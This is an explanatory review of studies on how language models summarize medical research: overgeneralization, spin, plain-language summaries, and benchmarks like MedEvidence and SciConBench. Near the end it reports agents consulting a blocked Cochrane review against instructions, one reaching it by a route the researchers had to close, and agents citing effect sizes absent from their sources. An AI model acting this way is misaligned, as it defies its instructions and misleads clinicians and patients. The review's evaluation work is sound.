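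Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries added a broad conclusion that was not in the abstract.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" prompt | Prompt demanding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested | Not tested |
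| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

These figures slightly understate the problem, because a model could introduce a broad conclusion only into the 80 abstracts that lacked one. LLaMA 3.3 did so in 71 of them (89%).

The models sometimes narrowed a broad claim instead, but the newer ones did this in at most 7 of 100 summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee also report the number of broad summaries minus the number of broad originals, a net figure in which the two kinds of change cancel out. Claude 2 broadened 10 of all 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, so its net figure was close to zero. Evaluators should therefore count broadening and narrowing separately.

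Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. Given the same medical abstracts and the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a broad conclusion in 50% of its summaries and ChatGPT-4o in 65%. LLaMA 2 did so in 51% and LLaMA 3.3 in 89%. But ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, did so in 41%. They ran most of the newer models through chat websites and the older ones through a programming interface, so the settings differed as well.

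They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 40 summaries, while only 20 of the original abstracts did, and there were so few abstracts that even this doubling fell just short of statistical significance.

Most models did worse when instructed not to introduce any inaccuracies. This instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have prompted it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they didn't test this explanation. They also tried only one wording, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with it. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, helped more. The odds of a broad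 conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, though people using a chat website usually can't change this setting.

### The comparison with human summaries

For the 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained a broad conclusion. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were more likely than the experts' to contain a broad conclusion, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (3.06 to 7.70).

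The paper describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, that ratio would put the AI figure at 76%, less than twice as high. The paper likewise describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but 89 of the summaries and 20 of the abstracts did.

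Other people's summaries of the study added errors. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeated the "five times" figure and applied it to ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts covered only 600 AI summaries, none from a Llama model. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, put the share of "inaccurate conclusions" at up to 73%, but the researchers had measured only whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the original texts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that expert authors writing for doctors are a demanding comparison, and that press offices have stronger incentives to exaggerate.

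### Is a broader claim a wrong one?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that the models departed from the original wording but argues that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. Grawitch adds that abstracts are unusually cautious and researchers routinely generalize much further in their discussion sections. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between how strongly an author words a claim and how well the evidence supports it.

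The point about warrant is fair, but abstracts may be less cautious than Grawitch supposes. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of journal articles. Except in the social sciences and humanities, authors tended to word the claim more cautiously in the discussion than in the abstract or the conclusions. If the model's ratings are right, the abstract is a lenient baseline for judging summaries in medicine, and a tool that can't get past a paywall will often start from one of the strongest versions of a finding. Grawitch's argument holds up better in the social sciences.

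An inference that the model doesn't mark as its own is a fault in a summary, even if it is well supported, because the reader can't tell it apart from the trial's findings.

Verb tense is harder to defend as a criterion. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, showed people different versions of real health headlines. Readers rated a headline like "Exercise helps teens quit smoking" as slightly more important and more generalizable than one about "some teens", but they saw no difference between "helps" and "helped". In Peters and Chin-Yee's results for the four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that shifted from past to present tense, for every prompt. This is probably because a generic claim is in the present tense by definition. The overall score therefore can't distinguish a summary that dropped an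 important limit from one that only changed a verb's tense, so an evaluator should report each shift separately.

The three shifts also leave out a more serious one, from association to cause. It appears in one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples of changed tense, an abstract on women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. In the abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a scale that researchers use to detect this kind of exaggeration, with four levels: no stated relationship, correlation, conditional cause ("might cause") and outright cause. An evaluator could place each original claim and its summary on this scale and count the summaries that move up. A person should check the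 hedged claims, because *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* cites earlier research in which ChatGPT had particular trouble classifying them.

There seems to be no formal replication on models from late 2025 or 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this test of one article anecdotal. The published rates therefore describe models that have since been replaced, and they don't show whether current models are better or worse.

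### How people and models read a generic claim

A summary can copy an author's sentence word for word and still mislead readers who take it more broadly than the author meant. In *Generics in science communication* (*Public Understanding of Science*, 2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues tested how different groups read such sentences. They wrote each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in a generic, a past-tense and a hedged form. A typical generic version was "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events."

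The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Everyone rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. For generic claims, the ratings differed from those of laypeople as follows:

| Group | How widely the claim applies | Credibility |
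|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, so the relevant expertise may be knowledge of the particular field rather than general scientific training. A psychologist who writes a generic claim for the public may communicate more than intended, even when no AI is involved.

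Taken together, the groups of people and models rated past-tense claims 0.36 points less widely applicable than generic ones, and slightly more credible. This conflicts with Clelland and Haigh's result, perhaps because their readers were not experts. Laypeople in the newer study still read past-tense claims as applying fairly broadly, and Peters and colleagues doubt that the past tense reliably prevents overgeneralization. This weakens the 2025 paper's suggestion that developers automatically add an instruction to users' prompts to report results in the past tense.

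The models' high ratings may be reasonable. A great deal of evidence shows that statins prevent heart attacks, and DeepSeek often cited related research to support its ratings. The scales also didn't separate how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the rater believes the finding holds. Because the models rated single sentences instead of writing summaries, the results can suggest why models write generic claims but can't show how often they do.

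The participants also chose the wording they thought best for a statistically significant result of medium size. Of those who made a choice, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 dropped the reference to the study much more often than people did, choosing the second wording in 26 of 50 trials and the first in the other 24. DeepSeek chose the second wording only twice.

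### Spin in the source

Sometimes the exaggeration is already in the paper. Spin is wording by a study's authors that makes the results look more favorable than they are. They can draw attention away from a disappointing main result, overstate a benefit or play down harms. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that about 60% of abstracts contained spin when the trial's main result was not statistically significant. Spin occurs in published studies, so it is a different problem from studies going unpublished. A summary that repeats spin from the paper will still pass a faithfulness check.

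Yun and colleagues tested 22 models from about 2023 and 2024 on pairs of abstracts from an earlier experiment with human experts. For that experiment, researchers took 30 abstracts of cancer trials with no statistically significant main results, in which the authors had overstated the treatment's benefit. They rewrote each abstract without spin, kept it within 25 words of the original length, and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A".

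In one pair, both versions reported the same hazard ratio for cancer progression, 0.92 (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference. The spun abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, while the rewritten one concluded that it was "not more effective". The rewritten version also added the death rates, which were similar in the two groups. So the two versions in a pair can differ in the facts they report as well as in their wording, which is reasonable because leaving out unhelpful results is a form of spin.

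The models rated how beneficial treatment A would be to patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.38 points. It had raised the experts' ratings by 0.71 points, less than it raised those of any of the 22 models. The experts had also rated the spun trials as less rigorous and less important, which suggests they were somewhat wary.

The models could often recognize spin when asked to look for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, although the average across the models was 67% and guessing would give 50%. But even the models that detected spin well gave higher ratings when it was present.

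Yun and colleagues then tried several prompts and repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin. The table shows how much spin raised the benefit rating on average.

| Prompt | 30 pairs edited by people | 150 pairs edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rating question alone | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Question plus the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
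| Question plus the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Look for spin first, then answer, in one prompt | 1.14 | Some reduction |

Asking a model to look for spin before answering worked best on the first set, but the effect of spin was still larger than the experts' 0.71. Supplying the correct verdict worked best on the second set, but a user who doesn't know the verdict can't do this. The baseline effect was smaller on the second set, possibly because GPT-4o removed less of the spin than human editors had. No human experts rated the second set.

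These prompts named the fault to look for, so they were more specific than Peters and Chin-Yee's general instruction to be accurate. That may be why they helped, but the two studies measured different things. Yun and colleagues tested the prompts only on ratings, so we don't know whether the prompts would also reduce spin in summaries.

To test whether spin carried over into plain-language summaries, Yun and colleagues asked all 22 models to rewrite both versions of the 30 cancer abstracts for a fifth-grader. Three models then rated the treatment's benefit from the rewritten text alone. Spin in the original still raised the ratings, by 2.47 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, 3.59 with GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. The result depended more on the judge than on the model that wrote the summary. All three judges were themselves susceptible to spin, and no lay readers took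 part. The test is good evidence that spin survives simplification, but it can't show how much a patient would be misled or whether the models made the spin worse.

Models can also understate or omit harms when they aren't summarizing a spun abstract. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) asked four models to briefly summarize the evidence on six treatments for multiple myeloma and a related disease, without supplying any papers. Two hematologists found no hallucinations in Claude 3.5's summaries, the best of the four, but noted that they often minimized or omitted evidence of toxicity.

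### Plain-language summaries and their readers

*ReLay* (2026) cites an estimate that medical writers spend an average of more than 165 minutes on each plain-language summary, and that language models can cut drafting time by over 40%. But a good readability score is not evidence that a summary is accurate. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical trials written by three early models. They rated Alpaca's summaries as more factual than the simpler ones by GPT-4 and Llama-2, which contained more false additions.

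More recent trials of AI plain-language summaries are encouraging. In *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) compared 18 ChatGPT-4o summaries with the published human summaries of the same reviews. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group and two laypeople rated each summary without knowing who had written it. On scales from 1 to 10, ChatGPT's summaries scored one point higher for information and for level of detail, and two points higher for readability. The raters would have submitted 64% of the ChatGPT summaries for publication and 36% of the human ones.

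Published human summaries are evidently not a very high standard. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues note that many are hard to read and depart from Cochrane's own guidelines. Raters can judge readability and detail without opening the review, so a summary that sounded informative but misreported a result could still score well on both.

*Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (Devane, Pope and colleagues, 2026) reports HIET-1, a randomized trial of reader comprehension. Adults online read either three summaries that people had produced with ChatGPT and then checked, or the three published human summaries of the same reviews. Among the 453 people in the analysis, the average score on ten comprehension questions was 88.9% in the AI-assisted group and 89.0% in the human summary group.

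The trial aimed to show that the AI-assisted summaries were no more than ten percentage points worse than the human ones. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.9 to 2.0 points, so the trial met that aim easily. Trust was also about equal, at 3.98 and 3.91. Participants couldn't tell the two kinds apart, and attributed about 56% of the AI-assisted summaries and 55% of the human ones to AI. The trial was limited in that it covered only three reviews and all the participants rated their English at 7 out of 10 or better.

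HIET-1 supports using AI to draft summaries that people then check. It can't show that ChatGPT's drafts were faithful, because the team corrected numerical errors in them before the trial. If those errors had stayed in, readers might have understood the wrong numbers just as well. A patient who asks a chatbot to simplify a review gets a draft that nobody has corrected.

A comprehension test doesn't compare the summary with its source. Suppose a trial studied only people over 70 living at home, and its summary reads "The supplement prevents falls". Every reader could correctly answer a question about what the supplement is supposed to do, even though the summary omits who was studied. Basing the correct answers on the source instead of the summary would expose some errors, but only those the questions cover.

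Comprehension tests would reveal more about faithfulness if they included questions about scope. For example, people who have read a summary of trial A could be asked whether the result applies to a 50-year-old, or to someone in a nursing home. The study of generic claims suggests that laypeople will often answer too broadly, even when they read the author's own wording. Questions about how sure the researchers are would also be useful, though the standard wording for certainty needs to be tested separately.

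Every summary leaves something out. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that what matters is whether readers can recover the missing context, and they want AI literature tools to report how much they removed and how recoverable it is. A link to the paper makes everything recoverable, but only for readers who open it. A tool could help other readers by listing the population, comparison and length of follow-up under each summary.

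## Comparing AI conclusions with those of published reviews

A tool that summarizes one trial fairly may still misstate what ten trials show together. For many medical questions, a systematic review already gives an expert answer, and evaluators compare the tool's conclusion with that answer. They can give the tool the studies the reviewers used, or give it only the question and make it search for studies itself.

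Giving the tool the studies isolates its reasoning, because a poor search can't cause a wrong conclusion. Making the tool search for the studies is closer to how people use it, but the published review is usually online too, so the tool may find the review and copy its conclusion.

### Supplying the reviewers' studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. The model reads the studies behind the reviewers' finding, in full if they are open access and as abstracts if not, then picks one of five answers.

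| Answer | When it counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Higher | The reviewers concluded that the outcome was higher, even if only tentatively |
| Lower | The reviewers concluded that the outcome was lower, even if only tentatively |
| No difference | The reviewers reported no difference or no significant difference |
| Uncertain effect | The reviewers analyzed the data but were too unsure to draw a conclusion |
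| Insufficient data | The reviewers had no data, or too little to analyze |

Three annotators wrote the questions by hand. They kept a question only if studies with usable numbers made up at least 75% of the weight in the review's meta-analysis, so the models had most of the data they needed.

The 25 models date from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its answers correct (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. Without being given the studies, DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4%.

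Three clinicians also answered 20 of the questions from the same material, spending about ten minutes on each, and averaged 71.7%. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lag behind experts, but 20 questions are too few to establish this. The clinicians' scores ranged from 65% (13 correct) to 75% (15 correct), and the lowest is within DeepSeek V3's confidence interval. More strikingly, the clinicians disagreed with the Cochrane answer more than a quarter of the time, even though they were given the same studies.

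The lowest scores don't reliably measure medical reasoning, because the scoring software rejected any answer that didn't exactly match one of the five labels. Eight models produced a valid label for fewer than 60% of the questions. Even DeepSeek V3 lost credit on one question because it put the correct answer, "lower", in bold type.

The models also did worse with longer material, averaging 50.4% on questions with only abstracts and 29.8% on questions with only full papers. Those were different questions, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty. When the researchers replaced full papers with abstracts for the same questions, most of the weakest models improved and most of the best ones got worse. Evidently, a strong model can use the extra detail in a full paper, but a weak one has trouble with it.

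### Uncertain effects and conflicting studies

All the models did badly on questions where the right answer was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose it, and often chose "no difference" instead. The two answers are easy to confuse, but "no difference" is a conclusion about the treatment's effect, while "uncertain effect" means that the effect is unknown.

One question concerned a trial in schools during the COVID-19 pandemic that compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for people who had been in contact with a case. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 was given a rate ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, and answered "no difference". That interval is compatible with a quarter fewer infections or a fifth more. The ratio also covered only infections with symptoms,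 while the question was about all infections. None of the other models answered correctly either.

But MedEvidence's labels blur the distinction. The annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference", although a non-significant result may only mean that the trials were too small to detect a difference. So some of the models' confusion between the two labels may be reasonable given the evidence. The annotators also recorded "may reduce" as "lower", so a model could drop "may" and still get full credit.

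Accuracy also depended on how well the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own supported the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did.

A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports alone, because pooling their results narrows the confidence interval. For example, three trials compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths in CPR by untrained bystanders. None found a significant difference in survival, but the pooled result favored continuous compressions, with a risk ratio for survival of 1.21 (1.01 to 1.46). A model tallied the trials' separate findings instead of pooling their data, and answered "no difference" because all three had found similar survival rates.

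A model can also repeat a weak analysis from its source. In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group and by a smaller, non-significant amount in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue, but a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the groups differ. The Cochrane reviewers compared the groups directly and found no difference. Again, no model reached the same conclusion as the reviewers.

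The fall from 92% to 41% results partly from the method, because DeepSeek V3 also produced the measure of agreement. Polzak and colleagues gave it one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing with the review if the model's answer matched the review's. A question that is hard for DeepSeek V3 will therefore tend to get both a low agreement score and a wrong final answer. For questions with only one study, the two measurements are practically the same test.

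To check the measure, two clinicians each judged single studies for 50 questions, and on average they agreed with DeepSeek V3 74% of the time. This is only mildly reassuring, because two raters answering a yes-or-no question often agree by chance. Other models also did better when more of the studies agreed with the review, so the effect is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Using people, or a model that isn't being tested, to judge the individual studies would avoid the problem.

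The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models to summarize each study's design and grade its evidence before answering. The prompt did not consistently help, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%.

### Written conclusions and falsified evidence

A choice among five labels is much easier to score than a written conclusion, but it leaves out most of what a conclusion contains. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, had models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from 2018 to 2025, using only the abstracts of the studies. Three LLM judges compared each conclusion with the original and scored it from 0 to 5. The table shows the average scores for five of the models.

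| Model | Title only | Title only, reasoning in steps | Abstracts of the included studies | Falsified abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.27 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.98 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the best score in the study, 3.17, when it had to find the abstracts itself in a collection of 25,000. It scored practically the same when given the correct abstracts, so search did not limit its performance.

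The top scores are less impressive given the second column, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.90 and o4-mini scored 2.70 without any abstracts. The models may have memorized the evidence, or a title may be enough to guess a plausible conclusion. Either way, the abstracts added only 0.26 points for Gemini and 0.09 for o4-mini, so MedMeta is a weak test of how well the stronger models use abstracts.

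MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, did better than Gemma when both worked from memory, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once both had the abstracts. In MedEvidence, medical training did not help and usually lowered accuracy. Labeling a model as medical is therefore weak evidence that it will combine studies well.

MedMeta has its own circularity. Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions Gemini 2.5 Flash judged possible to infer from the abstracts, which may have favored that model in the test. One of the three judges, o4-mini, was also one of the models tested.

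Nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or biohealth and around two years' experience scored a sample of conclusions by Gemma and MedGemma. Their scores correlated with the judges' at 0.65 to 0.81, and the averages were close. But on a single conclusion, the people and the judges could easily differ by more than a point on the five-point scale. The judges seem good enough for comparing average scores but not for grading a single conclusion.

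To create the falsified evidence, Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All the models wrote coherent conclusions from the reversed claims, and their scores fell to about 1, below their scores with only a title. The researchers call this a critical vulnerability.

It is unclear what the models should have done. Their conclusions were faithful to their sources but false. Every abstract supported the wrong conclusion, so comparing them would have revealed little, and only outside knowledge could have exposed the problem. Yet a tool that favored prior knowledge over its sources would also dismiss a new trial that overturned an old belief. The best response would be to report what the abstracts claim and warn that they conflict with well-known results, but a score for agreement with the original conclusion gives little credit for a warning. A more realistic test would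 falsify one abstract in a set of eleven, the median number in MedMeta, and count how often the model identifies it.

The falsified abstracts showed that BERTScore is a bad metric for detecting wrong conclusions. It compares texts by the similarity of their words' meanings, so it should handle paraphrases better than a plain word count. However, its score for Gemini's conclusions barely dropped, from 0.855 when they came from the real abstracts to 0.845 when they came from the falsified ones.

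### Making the tool search

In SciConBench, Jung and colleagues give the tool only a question. They used a version of GPT-5 to turn the "Objectives" section of each Cochrane review into a question that keeps the original population, intervention, comparator and outcome. The reference answer is the review's "Authors' conclusions" section. The set had 9,214 questions by October 2026, and an automated process adds new reviews every month.

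Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and found that 92% were faithful to the original objectives. One of the unfaithful questions asked about the benefits and harms of stem cell injections for arthritic knees, and then about how to keep the evidence up to date. The second part came from the reviewers' plans for maintaining their review, so a tool that ignored it would have given a better medical answer.

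To score an answer, the software splits it and the reference conclusion into atomic facts, which an LLM judge then labels. Recall is the usual factual recall, but the precision formula adds a penalty for contradictions:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{N}\times\left(1-\frac{C}{N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of facts in the answer, $S$ is the number that the review supports, and $C$ is the number that it contradicts. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

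$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose an answer contains 10 facts, of which the review supports 6, contradicts 1 and doesn't mention 3. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the answer conveys half of the reference facts, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.52.

An F1 score may penalize a serious error only mildly. An answer could include nine correct details about a review, such as the population and the length of follow-up, and one false claim that the supplement prevents falls when the review found no effect. Its precision would still be 0.9. Evaluators should therefore report separately whether the main conclusion matches the review's.

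### How well the judge agrees with doctors

The judge is GPT-5.4 mini. Jung and colleagues compared its labels with those of two medical doctors on 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall.

| | Precision: same label | Precision: kappa | Recall: same label | Recall: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two doctors | 69.1% | 0.519 | 83.2% | 0.658 |
| Judge and each doctor, on average | 69.5% | 0.512 | 85.4% | 0.695 |

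The judge agreed with the doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. This is a good reason to use it in place of a second doctor, especially since it takes two seconds per fact and the doctors took about six minutes. But the two doctors disagreed on about three facts in ten, so the precision labels are far from objective.

Consistent disagreements can bias the results because, unlike random ones, they don't mostly cancel out over thousands of facts. For example, the judge sometimes treated two clinical terms with the same meaning as different, which would count against a tool that paraphrases freely. The check is weakest for contradictions, the most serious kind of error, because the doctors' final labels included only 19 contradicted facts.

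### Scores with and without the published review

Leakage is the main difficulty in testing a tool that searches. A model may have learned the reference answer in training, or it may find it online during the test. Jung and colleagues addressed the first problem by using 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the original models. They addressed the second by running each system with and without a filter that blocked the reference review and pages likely to repeat it. The table gives the F1 scores for eight systems.

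| System | No search | Search | Search, review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | Not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | Not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
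| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Blocking the review lowered the scores of all 12 systems tested, by between 0.020 and 0.172. The best system, o3-deep-research, lost a third of its score. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the unblocked performance came from finding the published answer rather than from synthesizing studies. The agents sometimes looked up the review even though they were instructed not to.

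When a filter blocked the review, searching was hardly better than answering from memory. Of the seven models tested both ways, none gained more than 0.022 from searching, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse. The models may already have known most of the relevant trials, which are often much older than the review.

Some of the loss could come from the filter, which blocks web pages just for mentioning Cochrane, as many legitimate papers do. Jung and colleagues checked 150 search results and pages by hand and found that about 7% of what the filter had blocked was harmless, so overblocking probably explains only a small part of the loss.

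The filter also lets some leakage through. It caught every copy of a reference review in the sample but missed some indirect sources, such as news coverage. During the tests, one model reached a review by a route the researchers hadn't foreseen and had to close. Cochrane also updates its reviews, usually without changing the conclusion. An earlier version can get past the filter or may already be in a model's training data, whatever the new version's publication date. The blocked scores could therefore be too high as well as too low.

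Whether the blocked or the unblocked score matters more depends on the user. If a patient's question already has a good Cochrane review, a tool should find that review and report it accurately, so the unblocked score is more relevant. The blocked score is a better guide for questions that nobody has reviewed. Even when systems could access the published answer, the best one scored only 0.508.

### Newer models

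The September 2026 release of the benchmark tested seven newer models with the filter on. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, with a precision of 0.440 and a recall of 0.450. The other six scored between 0.299 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 0.324, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored well above o3-deep-research's 0.337, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The newer test used a different set of 185 reviews, dated July 2025 to September 2026, and some of these may have been published before a newer model's training data ends. SciConBench's public dashboard tracks models on both a fixed core set of questions and fresh ones, which should make comparisons over time easier.

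Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of the seven (0.481) and the lowest precision (0.264). It conveyed more of the reviewers' conclusions than GPT-6.1 Sol did but also added more that the judge couldn't match to the review. A reader who mainly worries about missing a conclusion might prefer it, despite its lower F1.

### Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three products that people already use for health questions. They didn't block the published reviews.

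| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of facts contradicted | Answers with at least one contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence was clearly the best of the three, with an F1 score slightly above o3-deep-research's 0.508, but it still conveyed only about half of the reviewers' conclusions.

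The figures in the last column depend heavily on the length of the answers, so they may be less alarming than they look. OpenEvidence's answers contained roughly 30 facts each. If the judge wrongly labeled one fact in a hundred as contradicted, and these errors were independent, about a quarter of 30-fact answers would contain at least one such error.

Measuring the share of answers that contain a contradicted fact can also reverse a ranking. DR Tulu, a small open research agent, had the lowest F1 of all the systems. With the filter on, only 44.8% of its answers contained a contradicted fact, compared with 80.6% for GPT-5.1. But 5.3% of DR Tulu's facts contradicted the review, compared with 4.5% of GPT-5.1's. DR Tulu looked safer only because its answers averaged 16 facts, while GPT-5.1's averaged 53. Evaluators should report the rate per fact alongside the rate per answer.

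The questions were also more precise and formal than those most people type into Google, and each came with a request for a paragraph on the strengths, limitations, uncertainty and contradictions of the evidence. A worried parent's five-word query might get a worse answer, or a simpler one with less room for error.

### Errors in the agents' logs

A tool can score low because it failed to find the evidence or because it misused what it found. To tell which, Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs of the models' work. Eighteen had errors of synthesis and six had errors in finding or choosing sources, so at least four had both.

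Two errors of synthesis stood out. Some agents claimed that a treatment worked when the reviewers had called the evidence very uncertain, even after retrieving the Cochrane review. Others reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved. The search errors were more ordinary. Agents opened older studies when newer and better ones were available, or used studies of the wrong population or treatment, which led to conclusions that were too broad.

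Twenty logs are too few for reliable percentages, but the pattern fits the MetaSyn results, in which models left out about half of the right studies they received. It also fits the MedEvidence and MedMeta results, in which models given the right studies still often reached the wrong conclusion. Better search alone is therefore unlikely to fix these tools.

### "Not supported" does not mean "false"

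With the filter on, the review supported 45.0% of the facts in o3-deep-research's answers and contradicted 6.3%. The remaining 48.7% were "not supported", which means only that the judge didn't find them in the review. Some may be false, and some may come from good trials. An F1 of 0.337 therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of a tool's statements are wrong.

The judge also works only from the review's abstract and plain-language summary, while a full Cochrane review can run to well over a hundred pages. A correct detail that appears only in the body of the review would probably count as not supported.

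Even "contradicted" can be too harsh. In an example from Jung and colleagues, o3-deep-research was asked about surgery for bleeding in the brain and wrote that large trials had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery with early open surgery. The Cochrane review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The researchers present this as an error about the direction of the effect, but the two statements could both be true, because the tool's is about early open surgery and the review's covers clot removal more generally. The tool's answer may still have misled readers, but by leaving out the other kinds of surgery rather than by contradicting the review.

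In a much clearer example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence shows the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, is a powerful way to prevent heart disease. The reviewers had found the effect on major cardiovascular outcomes inconclusive, based on evidence of low to very low certainty.

The scoring also penalizes fuller answers. The reference conclusions contain about 10 facts on average. For a conclusion with 10 facts, an answer that conveys exactly those facts has a precision, recall and F1 of 1. If the answer adds 20 correct facts that are in the trials but not in the review's abstract, its precision falls to 0.33 and its F1 to 0.50, although it is more informative and just as accurate.

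Something like this probably affected GPT-5.1. With the filter on, it made about 16 supported statements per answer, compared with about 13 for o3-deep-research. But it made 53 statements in total, compared with 30, so its precision was only 0.294, against 0.441. Jung and colleagues see the penalty as a strength because it stops a tool from raising its score by writing more. This is reasonable if the extra statements are padding or guesses, but the score penalizes useful detail in the same way. Experts could check a sample of the "not supported" statements against the original trials and report how many are false.

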